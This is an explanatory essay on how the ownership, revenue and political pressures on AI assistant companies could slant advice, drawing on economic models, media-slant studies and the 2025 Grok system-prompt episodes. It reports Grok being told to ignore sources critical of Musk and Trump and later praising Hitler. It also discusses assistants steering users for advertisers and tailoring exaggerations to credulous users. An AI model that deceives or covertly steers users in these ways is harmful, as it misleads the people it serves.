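# How the ownership and incentives of AI assistants could bias advice and shape public opinion

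## AI assistants, their owners and the people who ask them for advice

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, that answers questions in conversation. People use assistants to look up facts, draft letters, write software, compare products, think through medical or legal problems and make sense of politics. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A company builds the model, decides how it should behave and runs it on computers the company owns or rents. The assistant's owner is that company and the people who control it.

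Owners of AI assistants have revenue and reputations to protect, and some have political aims. Someone who asks an assistant which phone to buy, or what a ballot measure would do, usually can't tell whether any of those interests influenced the answer.

### How companies build and run an assistant

The first stage is pre-training. Engineers gather a very large collection of documents (web pages, books, software code) and have the model predict, piece by piece, how each one continues. Each prediction slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After trillions of predictions, the model reproduces the grammar, facts and styles of argument in the text, along with its opinions and imbalances. The company chooses which documents to include and in what proportions, but nobody there reads more than a tiny fraction of them.

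Before post-training, a model makes a poor adviser. It may continue a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Post-training teaches it to answer. Staff and contractors write example answers for the model to imitate. People or other models then compare answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some companies also have a model grade answers against written principles. Owners have the most control over tone, refusals and the handling of contested subjects during post-training. If a company tells its raters to prefer cautious answers about abortion, the model becomes more cautious on that subject. The model can also become more agreeable because raters like answers that agree with them, even if nobody intended that.

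Some companies publish a model specification, a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Broadly, these documents put the company's own limits first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. A specification describes the behavior the company intends, which training can fail to produce.

The operator is whoever offers the assistant to the public. This is often the owner, but it can be a bank or a shop that rents the model. Operators steer the assistant with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. Changing an assistant through post-training takes weeks or months, but changing its system prompt takes minutes. The prompt may contain only the date and a request for short answers, or it may include an order to recommend the operator's own brand.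 xAI's changes to Grok are the best-known case of an owner using the system prompt to influence an assistant's answers on political subjects.

Many assistants also search the web before they answer. The software sends a query, retrieves some pages and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This keeps answers current, but it also adds another stage at which information is selected, because a search engine ranks the pages and the model uses only some of them. Selection can produce slant, a consistent lean in what an answer includes, stresses or leaves out. Every sentence in a slanted answer may be true, so checking facts one at a time can miss the slant.

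### Who controls the main assistants

When OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Control of the leading assistants is about as concentrated as Altman warned against, although the companies' legal forms vary considerably.

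Control is most concentrated at xAI, which makes Grok. xAI absorbed the social network X in March 2025, and Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, absorbed xAI in February 2026. Shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Musk held 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The votes come from a second class of stock that carries ten votes a share and elects a majority of the board. SpaceX warned investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk, its chief executive and chairman, would decide anything that needs shareholder approval. Musk therefore controls Grok, the network through which many people reach it, and much of the live material it uses to answer them.

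Mark Zuckerberg has comparable control over Meta, whose assistant is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. He owns less than 15% of the shares but has more than half of the votes. Technology founders favour such arrangements as protection from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Alphabet, which owns Google and so Gemini, has a similar structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes, according to its recent annual reports.

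Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a more elaborate corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and it has traded on Nasdaq since November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the voting arrangements in the filing. The seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

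Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board, so the founders cannot pick most of the directors by themselves. There are five seats, one of them empty at the time of the filing, and the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust is legally unusual because its trustees manage it for a purpose and not for the benefit of particular people. Neither special share pays its holder anything, but the separation of money from control is only partial. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares and would still gain when the price rises, even after giving away the 80% that each has pledged.

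A charity controls OpenAI, at least formally. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs ChatGPT, and can replace them at any time. When the company took this form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out in a critical comment piece, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board, because its power comes from a special class of stock. They present this as a risk to investors, since the law obliges the Foundation to put its mission above the share price.

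Two facts weaken the reassurance that obligation should give people who use ChatGPT. Under the 2025 arrangement, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The Foundation also gets richer when the company does, because its wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with equity and share rights worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

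The main Chinese developers range from large internet companies to start-ups. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a listed company. ByteDance, which runs the Doubao assistant, is private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, began with venture capital. All of them answer to the state as well as to shareholders, because Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Several of these companies also release their models for anyone to download. A firm in another country can then run a Chinese model under its own system prompt, and its customers may never learn who trained the model.

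Owners also have stakes in each other. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, and Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, put the sums in the billions of dollars. Anthropic in turn rents computing power from SpaceX under a contract that Axios put at $1.25 billion a month. Alphabet therefore profits when Claude does well, and Musk does too, less directly. This means an owner does not necessarily gain when its assistant talks down a competitor.

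### Revenue and reach

Companies earn money from AI assistants in four main ways. Individuals pay for subscriptions. Businesses pay for versions for their staff. Software developers pay, usually by the amount of text processed, to build their own products on the underlying model. Advertisers pay to appear beside or within the service. Anthropic depends mostly on businesses and developers, whereas Alphabet and Meta were advertising companies long before they had assistants. OpenAI started with subscriptions and added advertisements to ChatGPT in 2026.

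It can be hard to tell what an assistant earns. The AI division of Musk's SpaceX took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Its revenue was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), $2.56 billion in the second. The second-quarter total includes Grok subscriptions but does not list them separately, and the computing rented to Anthropic probably explains much of the increase. Anthropic also spends far more than it can yet cover. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), it will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns through billions.

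AI assistants have very large audiences. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its DevDay 2026 Recap in September. Alphabet announced in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the trade publication PPC Land. SpaceX counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, out of about 550 million monthly users of Grok and X combined. These are the companies' own counts, and the weekly and monthly totals are not directly comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month is counted in the monthly total but in only one of about four weekly totals, so the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than these figures make it appear.

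### Who asks, and about what

Repeated polls in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) show that the share of US adults using AI daily for personal purposes rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by February 2026 the most common uses of chatbots were searching for information and doing work, and one adult in ten turned to them for emotional support.

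McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites Pew as finding that about half of American adults use chatbots and that about 42% of those users search for information with them. The 42% may be too low, because Pew's chart of uses shows percentages of all adults. If the figure comes from that chart, more than four in five users search this way.

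Political use is less common but no longer marginal. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, found that 21% of American adults, or more than 50 million people, had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. It published the result in October under the title "Most adults think AI is developing too fast". The figure combines people who had used AI this way with people who only planned to, and learning about a candidate can mean anything from checking a name to asking for a recommendation. The best-known international figures for news in general come from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* of 2025, which found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news each week. Both figures are probably out of date, because general use has grown fast since then.

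Many of the people asking say they do not trust the technology. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that use was rising while trust stayed low. But people who distrust AI as an industry can still accept a fluent, specific answer about a dishwasher or a school board race, particularly when checking it would take half an hour.

### Three origins of bias

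Suppose an assistant keeps rating its owner's phone above a rival's. The bias could be intended, if someone wrote it into the system prompt or chose training examples that favour the phone. It could be incidental, a side effect of decisions made for another reason. Perhaps the company trained the model heavily on its own product manuals so that it could handle support questions, and the model learned more about that phone's strengths than about any other's. Or the bias could be inherited from the pre-training text, because reviewers across the web wrote more, and more warmly, about that phone.

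The buyer gets the same advice in each case, so a single answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but comparing models helps. If models from unrelated companies share the preference, inheritance is the most likely cause. If the preference appears only after post-training, the owner caused it, though perhaps not on purpose. Proving intent usually takes a witness or a document, such as a leaked prompt or an internal instruction to raters. Many cases stay unresolved because outsiders can rarely examine a leading commercial model as it was before post-training.

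An inherited bias can also become a deliberate one over time. If an owner discovers that its assistant has inherited a bias towards the owner's products, and keeps it because it helps sales, the owner has chosen that bias and can no longer excuse it as inherited.

Human advisers can have similar conflicts of interest, and societies have had a long time to deal with them. A lawyer owes duties to the client, and many countries make financial advisers disclose their commissions. Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice may pay nothing, a shop or an employer may have written the system prompt, and the owner can later retrain the model, so it can be unclear whose interests the advice serves. A share structure or a system prompt can show what an owner has the power to do. An experiment can show that a model is biased, or that a biased model changes what people choose. Only evidence from ordinary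 use can show whether any of this has changed what people buy or believe outside experiments.

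## Why an owner might bend advice, and what restrains it

In January 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI companies are on course to profit from manipulating their users for the benefit of advertisers and investors. Their essay, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, appeared on Schneier on Security after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already put ads in their AI products. Schneier and Sanders think Google's search engine now serves the company better than its users, and they expect the same to happen with AI assistants. Advertising has earned Google more than $1.6 trillion since 2001 and typically brings in 80% to 90% of its revenue.

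A conversation may give an owner more influence than a page of links does, because an assistant can respond to a person's questions and doubts. Someone planning a holiday can't tell whether an assistant suggested an airline because it suits them or because the airline pays for each mention. An answer to a political question might reflect the owner's views or payment from a political party.

Schneier and Sanders argue from motive and precedent. Their essay contains no documented case of a company selling the content of an answer. The precedent is mixed because some of what they dislike about Google's results is spam that other people make, which Google has its own reasons to remove. Economists' work on two related problems helps show when the motive matters. They have spent decades studying how much a listener can learn from a biased adviser and how much the owner of a news outlet affects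 its coverage.

### How much a listener can learn from a biased adviser

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows a number, x, that the listener does not. The listener chooses an action and wants it to equal x, while the adviser wants it to equal x + b, so b measures the conflict of interest. In the simplest version, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the one it wanted. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the adviser's message affects these losses only through the listener's action, and the listener can't check whether the message is true.

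Suppose x is the amount of online storage a customer needs, from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest plan), and the adviser sells storage. If b is 0.05, the seller wants the customer to buy 0.05 more than they need. The customer then can't rely on the seller to report the exact need honestly. If the customer believed exact figures, a seller who knew that the customer needed 0.50 would say 0.55. If the customer expected this and subtracted 0.05, the seller would say 0.60, and the customer would have to subtract more.

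The seller can still communicate by being vague. Sobel and Crawford proved that the adviser divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval x falls in. (The original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected without changing the theorem.)

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the intervals for the case in which every value of x is equally likely. A customer who learns only the interval does best to buy the amount at its midpoint. At each boundary between intervals, the seller must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or it would use one of them in cases meant for the other. Writing the boundaries as a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, that condition gives

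aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 when b is 0.05. Three intervals have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so w is about 0.133 and the boundaries fall at about 0.133 and 0.467. The seller can in effect say "a little", "a fair amount" or "a lot", and the customer buys 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. At the lower boundary the seller would like the customer to buy 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300, so it has no reason to shade the message.

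A fourth message is impossible, because the extra widths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than the whole scale. In general, the adviser can use p different messages only if p(p − 1) is less than 1/(2b). When b reaches 0.25, the adviser can't use even two messages, so the customer learns nothing useful.

A small conflict of interest therefore leaves advice fairly useful. At b = 0.05, the customer's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice. The advice is vaguest in the direction the seller favours, so a customer who hears "a lot" knows only that x is above 0.467. But a customer who knows b can allow for it, and so does not buy too much on average.

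The seller also suffers from this suspicion. Its average loss is about 0.018, but would be 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the truth. An owner could therefore gain from a promise of honesty that the public could verify. A model specification can include a promise of honesty, but users can't check whether a hidden system prompt contradicts it.

The model also takes b as a single known number. For an AI assistant, b must vary widely between questions. The owner has no stake in how long someone boils an egg, but a large one in whether they cancel their subscription. Few users could say how large the conflict of interest is on a given question, and many won't have thought about it.

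### Listeners who don't know the bias, or don't suspect one

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) summarises a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener knows that the adviser may be biased but not whether it is. Advice against the adviser's possible interest is then fully believable. A seller who says "you need very little storage" is credible, because a biased seller would have no reason to say it. Advice in the other direction becomes vague, even from an honest adviser. The listener's errors cancel out on average, because customers of a biased seller tend to buy too much, while customers of an honest one discount good advice and tend to buy too little. If this carries over to assistants, users will discount an honest owner's answers because other owners bend theirs.

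The results change more when some listeners take advice at face value. Suppose a share α of them do, and the rest understand the adviser's motives. Ottaviani and Squintani show that, if the scale has no upper limit, the adviser exaggerates by b/α, which grows as the credulous share shrinks.

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) proves that, in a broad class of cases, an adviser who cares about the average response of an audience can get exactly the response it wants if some listeners are credulous, even though the sophisticated ones all work out the truth. For example, an analyst might know that a share is worth $100 and want investors to value it at $105 on average. If half of them are credulous, the analyst says $110. The credulous half believe it and the others work back to $100, so the average is $105. If only a tenth are credulous, the analyst has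 to say $150 to get the same average.

The $150 forecast also shows a limit of the model, which assumes people stay equally credulous however exaggerated the claim is. In practice, a forecast 50% too high would make some of them suspicious. The model also assumes the adviser sends everyone the same message, which fits a published forecast better than an assistant. If an assistant could identify credulous users from how they write, its owner could give those users a forecast of $105 and get exactly the response it wanted from them, without a conspicuous exaggeration for others to notice.

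Warning people about bias protects those it reaches, but Ottaviani and Squintani find that it may leave the public as a whole with less information. When the scale has an upper limit, the adviser reveals exact values only in its lower part, and that part shrinks as the share of credulous people falls. Reducing the adviser's bias does not have this drawback.

Kartik and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend "Chinese walls", the rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. If every client were sophisticated, a bank would build the wall voluntarily, because clients' suspicion would only cost it money. When clients are credulous, the bank can profit from the conflict of interest, so the law may have to require the wall. OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers is a voluntary wall of this kind. On this theory, how much to rely on the promise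 depends partly on how many users would believe a biased answer.

### What audiences want and what owners choose

In the models of advice, the listener wants the truth. News audiences often also want news that agrees with their views, and a company can make money by supplying it. Slant can therefore come from what customers want as well as from the owner.

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to separate the influence of owners from that of readers in 433 American daily newspapers. They found phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted such phrases in each paper's news coverage and compared the result with how people in the paper's area voted, who owned the paper and where it sold.

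Newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language, even among those with the same owner. Within states, readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in slant, while owners explained about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either. Both shares look small partly because about 63% of the variation in the slant index was measurement error. Gentzkow and Shapiro also estimated that an average newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant. The margin of error is wide, but the estimate suggests that an owner who put politics ahead of readers would lose a noticeable amount of profit.

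This is reassuring about how owners in general affect a year of coverage across all subjects, but much less so about subjects in which an owner has a particular stake. Gentzkow and Shapiro themselves cite research finding that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. For an AI company, the equivalent subjects would include its products, its competitors and the regulation of AI. An assistant could score as neutral on a broad political test and still be slanted on these subjects.

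A particular owner can also matter far more than the average one. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) studied Sinclair Broadcast Group, a television company with a conservative reputation. In September 2017 Sinclair bought 14 local stations, ten of which broadcast their own news. Using transcripts from 743 stations across the country, Martin and McCrain compared changes at the newly bought stations with changes at other stations in the same markets over the same months. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced all the stations in a market, such as a hurricane or a shift in local opinion.

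After the purchase, the share of news time spent on national politics rose by about three percentage points, or a quarter of its usual level, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. The language of the national coverage moved right by about one standard deviation, measured across stations. The stations had leaned slightly left beforehand, so Sinclair had not simply bought stations that already shared its outlook. They lost an estimated 600 or so households a programme, or 2.5% of a typical audience, which was too small a loss to distinguish from zero in the few months of data.

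Sinclair probably had a financial motive as well as a political one. A company with stations in dozens of markets can make one national segment and show it everywhere, which costs less than reporting on each town council. The newly bought stations also increased their coverage of scandals involving President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have wanted to reduce. The coverage affected viewers whatever the motive, but some of that effect may have been a by-product of saving money.

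*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 216 purchases by the three largest owners of local stations. Coverage of local events and politicians fell by around 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar did, and did not change significantly after Gray did. So knowing that a large company owns an outlet is not enough to predict how its coverage will change. Audiences again responded very little to the changes, and Martin and colleagues conclude that this weakens the restraint on owners who interfere.

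The newspaper and television results conflict less than they appear to. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how much owners differ across the whole newspaper industry, where many may have had no political agenda. Martin and McCrain studied a single television owner with a central studio and strong views. Television news also includes weather, sport and crime, so viewers who dislike the politics may keep watching for the rest.

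AI assistants are closer to television in this respect. Someone who relies on an assistant to write software or draft letters is unlikely to stop using it over the tone of an occasional answer about taxes. One model also serves every town and most countries, much as Sinclair sends the same national segments to all its stations. But unlike a newspaper or television station, an assistant can give each user a different slant. If owners follow demand, their assistants will probably lean towards whatever each user already thinks. Competition for users may do little to stop an owner from promoting a cause of its own.

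### Pressure from governments

An owner may also bend answers to please someone with power over it. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model how a government can capture news media without censoring them. In the model, *n* outlets hold proof that the politician in office is bad. The politician gains *r* from staying in office and can offer each outlet a benefit to stay silent. If only one outlet publishes the story, it earns *a*, the value of the story's whole audience. Legal risk or public embarrassment makes benefits wasteful to deliver, so giving an outlet one dollar costs the politician *τ* dollars.

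If every other outlet stays silent, the one that reports the story gets the entire audience. The politician therefore has to pay each outlet as though it were the only one with the story, which costs τa per outlet and nτa in total. Capture is worthwhile only when n is below r/(τa). Suppose office is worth r = 12, the story is worth a = 2, and τ = 1.5. The politician would pay 9 to silence three outlets, but silencing five would cost 15, which is more than office is worth, so the story would come out.

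A government can reward an owner with favourable policy instead of cash. Besley and Prat cite the Fiat group, which until 2003 controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers and could gain from limits on Asian car imports or subsidies for new cars. An owner with other businesses gives a government more ways to reward it, which lowers τ and makes capture easier. Several owners of AI assistants are in this position. They need permits for data centres and approval for mergers, some sell services to governments, and Musk's SpaceX combines Grok with a rocket business that counts the US government as a major customer.

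The theory fits assistants imperfectly. In the model, all voters learn the truth once a single outlet publishes it. Assistants mostly repeat what other people have reported, so a story that an assistant omits is still available elsewhere, and the omission harms people who don't look further. A company may also soften its assistant's answers about a government without receiving any offer, because it expects trouble otherwise.

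### What restrains an owner

The most general restraint is the fear of losing users' trust. Suppose a bias would earn a company $50 million a year, and its discovery would cost the company $1 billion in lost business. The bias is profitable if the chance of discovery in a given year is below 5%. The fear of losing trust therefore restrains a company only from bias that someone can detect, and experiments with sponsored recommendations suggest that few users notice steering. Someone who is steered to the second-best dishwasher will probably never know, though they would blame the advice if the dishwasher flooded the kitchen. Researchers have a better chance of detecting bias than individual users because they can put the same question to several assistants thousands of times and compare the answers.

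When an assistant has rivals, losing users' trust costs its owner money, because disappointed users can switch. This restrains bias when switching is easy and at least one rival lacks the same motive. On a question about Google's phones, a user can compare Gemini with Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, sells no phones but is partly owned by Google. If all the main assistants come to depend on advertising, users won't be able to avoid it by switching. Competition also doesn't correct slant that users like. The newspapers Gentzkow and Shapiro studied followed their readers' politics because it was profitable.

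Paying customers have more leverage than people who use an assistant for free, and when a free assistant carries advertisements, the paying customers are the advertisers. Schneier and Sanders accept that companies will need to build trust if people and businesses are to keep buying subscriptions. A business that rents a model can test it before signing and can move a large contract if it finds a problem. A bank, for example, would soon notice if its own customer-service assistant recommended another bank. But the business is protecting itself, and after stopping the model's owner from bending the answers, it can still write a system prompt that bends them in its own favour, which leaves its customers no safer.

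Staff can restrain an owner by refusing to take part, resigning or speaking publicly. After Sinclair took over stations, some experienced news anchors resigned, according to press reports that Martin and McCrain cite, and Sinclair changed employment contracts to make leaving more costly. Staff are a stronger restraint when introducing a bias requires many people. Slanting a model through post-training involves writers, raters and engineers, any of whom might object, while changing a system prompt may need only one person.

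Leaks are best at exposing written instructions. A user can sometimes coax an assistant into revealing an order to favour a product or protect a politician, and an employee can copy the order. But an inherited bias that the company quietly kept may leave no document. Companies that know their prompts leak also have a reason to put anything embarrassing into training instead, where outsiders can't read it.

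Liability discourages false statements. Kartik and colleagues include legal penalties in their model, with larger penalties for larger lies. If the penalty is k times the square of the exaggeration, and the losses are quadratic as before, the adviser exaggerates by b/k. Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because the smallest lies carry almost no penalty. Real courts are less precise than this, since someone has to discover the falsehood, show that it caused a loss and decide that the case is worth bringing. This is plausible for a ruinous investment but unlikely for a slightly worse phone. Penalties for false statements also don't cover slanted advice made up of true statements, unless the law gives the adviser a duty of loyalty to the person asking.

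## How an owner's politics can reach the answers

An owner could slant an assistant's political answers at six points, from the training text to the software that checks each answer before the user sees it. Some of these changes take months and leave no public trace, while others can be made in minutes but tend to leak.

| Point of control | Speed and cost | Precision | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
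| Choice of training text | Months and very expensive for a new model; days or weeks to add text to an existing one | Low: shifts the general outlook on a subject | Almost none, unless the company publishes its data |
| Post-training examples and ratings | Weeks or months; moderate cost | Medium: can target one subject, with side effects on others | Only through tests of the answers |
| Written principles | A day to write, weeks to train into the model | Low: broad wording needs interpretation | High if published, though answers can depart from them |
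| System prompt | Minutes; almost free | Exact in wording, unpredictable in effect | Medium: prompts leak, and some companies publish them |
| Choice of search sources | Minutes to exclude a source, longer to change a ranking | High for current topics, none when the assistant doesn't search | Partial: users see the cited pages but not the excluded ones |
| Filters | Hours or days; cheap | High for names and phrases, poor at context | High for refusals, low for reworded answers |

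### Training text, ratings, principles and filters

Much of the evidence on training text comes from a study of governments, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with such news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the proportion reached 24% for some search terms. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking state media websites would miss most of them.

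Waight and colleagues then further pre-trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects had a weaker effect. A large commercial model is trained on far more text about China and would probably need more articles to shift as much. But an owner could use the same method, and further pre-training an existing model costs a small fraction of what training a new one does.

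Musk described a much bigger version of this in June 2025, when he wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result.

Post-training gives an owner more precise control over a model's politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado moved a model's scores on political tests left or right by briefly training it on politically aligned text. An owner can also shift a model's answers on a single subject through the guidelines it gives raters, which companies usually keep private.

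Written principles are easier to inspect, but they can leave room for interpretation. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. An even-handed answer about climate change might give each side equal space, or space in proportion to the evidence. Raters, or the model that grades the answers, have to choose between these readings, and a company can change how they choose without changing the published principle.

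A filter is separate software that checks a question or a draft answer and blocks or replaces it. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each, and counted the refusals. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek refused about 36%, and models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. China's internet regulator has reported that companies strengthened their filters for politically sensitive content. But Pan and Xu could not see inside the models, so some of the refusals may come from post-training rather than filters.

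False answers are harder for a user to notice than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Someone who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt it.

Most of what the public knows about the other two points of control, the system prompt and the choice of search sources, comes from Grok.

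### Grok from February to July 2025

Grok was not always an outlier. Early in 2025, Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute tested Grok-2 with questions about the coming German elections. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she found that nearly all its sources were official websites or mainstream news organisations and that its answers seemed balanced, even though Musk was then promoting right-wing content.

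xAI released Grok 3 that February, and the new model embarrassed its owner within days. Users reported that it named Donald Trump first when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and that it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. xAI dealt with the first problem by adding an instruction not to comment on death penalty cases. Then, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), users found that Grok's search instructions told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation.

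Igor Babuschkin of xAI confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it thinking it would help, that it was "obviously not in line with our values", and that xAI had reversed it after users complained. He later added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

This was a precise way to change a political answer, and it took almost no effort. The instruction removed the evidence against two people without telling Grok to praise anyone. The answer would still have cited real pages, so a user who checked every citation would have found nothing wrong.

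By April 13, Grok no longer named Musk or Trump when asked the same question, and said instead that the biggest spreader was difficult to identify. The Decoder got the new answer from both Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rephrasing the question, and inferred that xAI had changed it on purpose. That is plausible because two generations of a model are unlikely to drop the same answer by coincidence, but unlike in February, no instruction leaked to prove it.

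A much more conspicuous episode followed on May 14, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the system prompt early that morning, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

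xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and to set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Whoever made the May change had got round the existing review.

xAI had now blamed an individual employee twice in three months. If its account of May is true, one person, working overnight, changed what Grok posted across a social network. The public noticed because Grok raised South Africa in conversations that had nothing to do with it. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

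In June, a user on X complained that Grok had described right-wing violence as deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that in early July xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then answered one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it was unclear whether Musk himself was driving the changes.

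Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, then restored it on July 15. Its apology also blamed instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was replying to, some of which were extremist. Probably nobody at xAI wanted Grok's posts, which damaged the company. An owner can word a system prompt exactly and still have little idea how it will affect the model's answers across millions of conversations.

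Musk had more success with a narrower correction. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite topic of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). This is the clearest link in this case between an owner's stated wish and a changed answer.

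### What the New York Times measured

Individual answers can mislead, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and people share the most striking results. The New York Times therefore tested Grok more systematically, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The newspaper used Grok's API, the interface for developers, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

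With its May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy.

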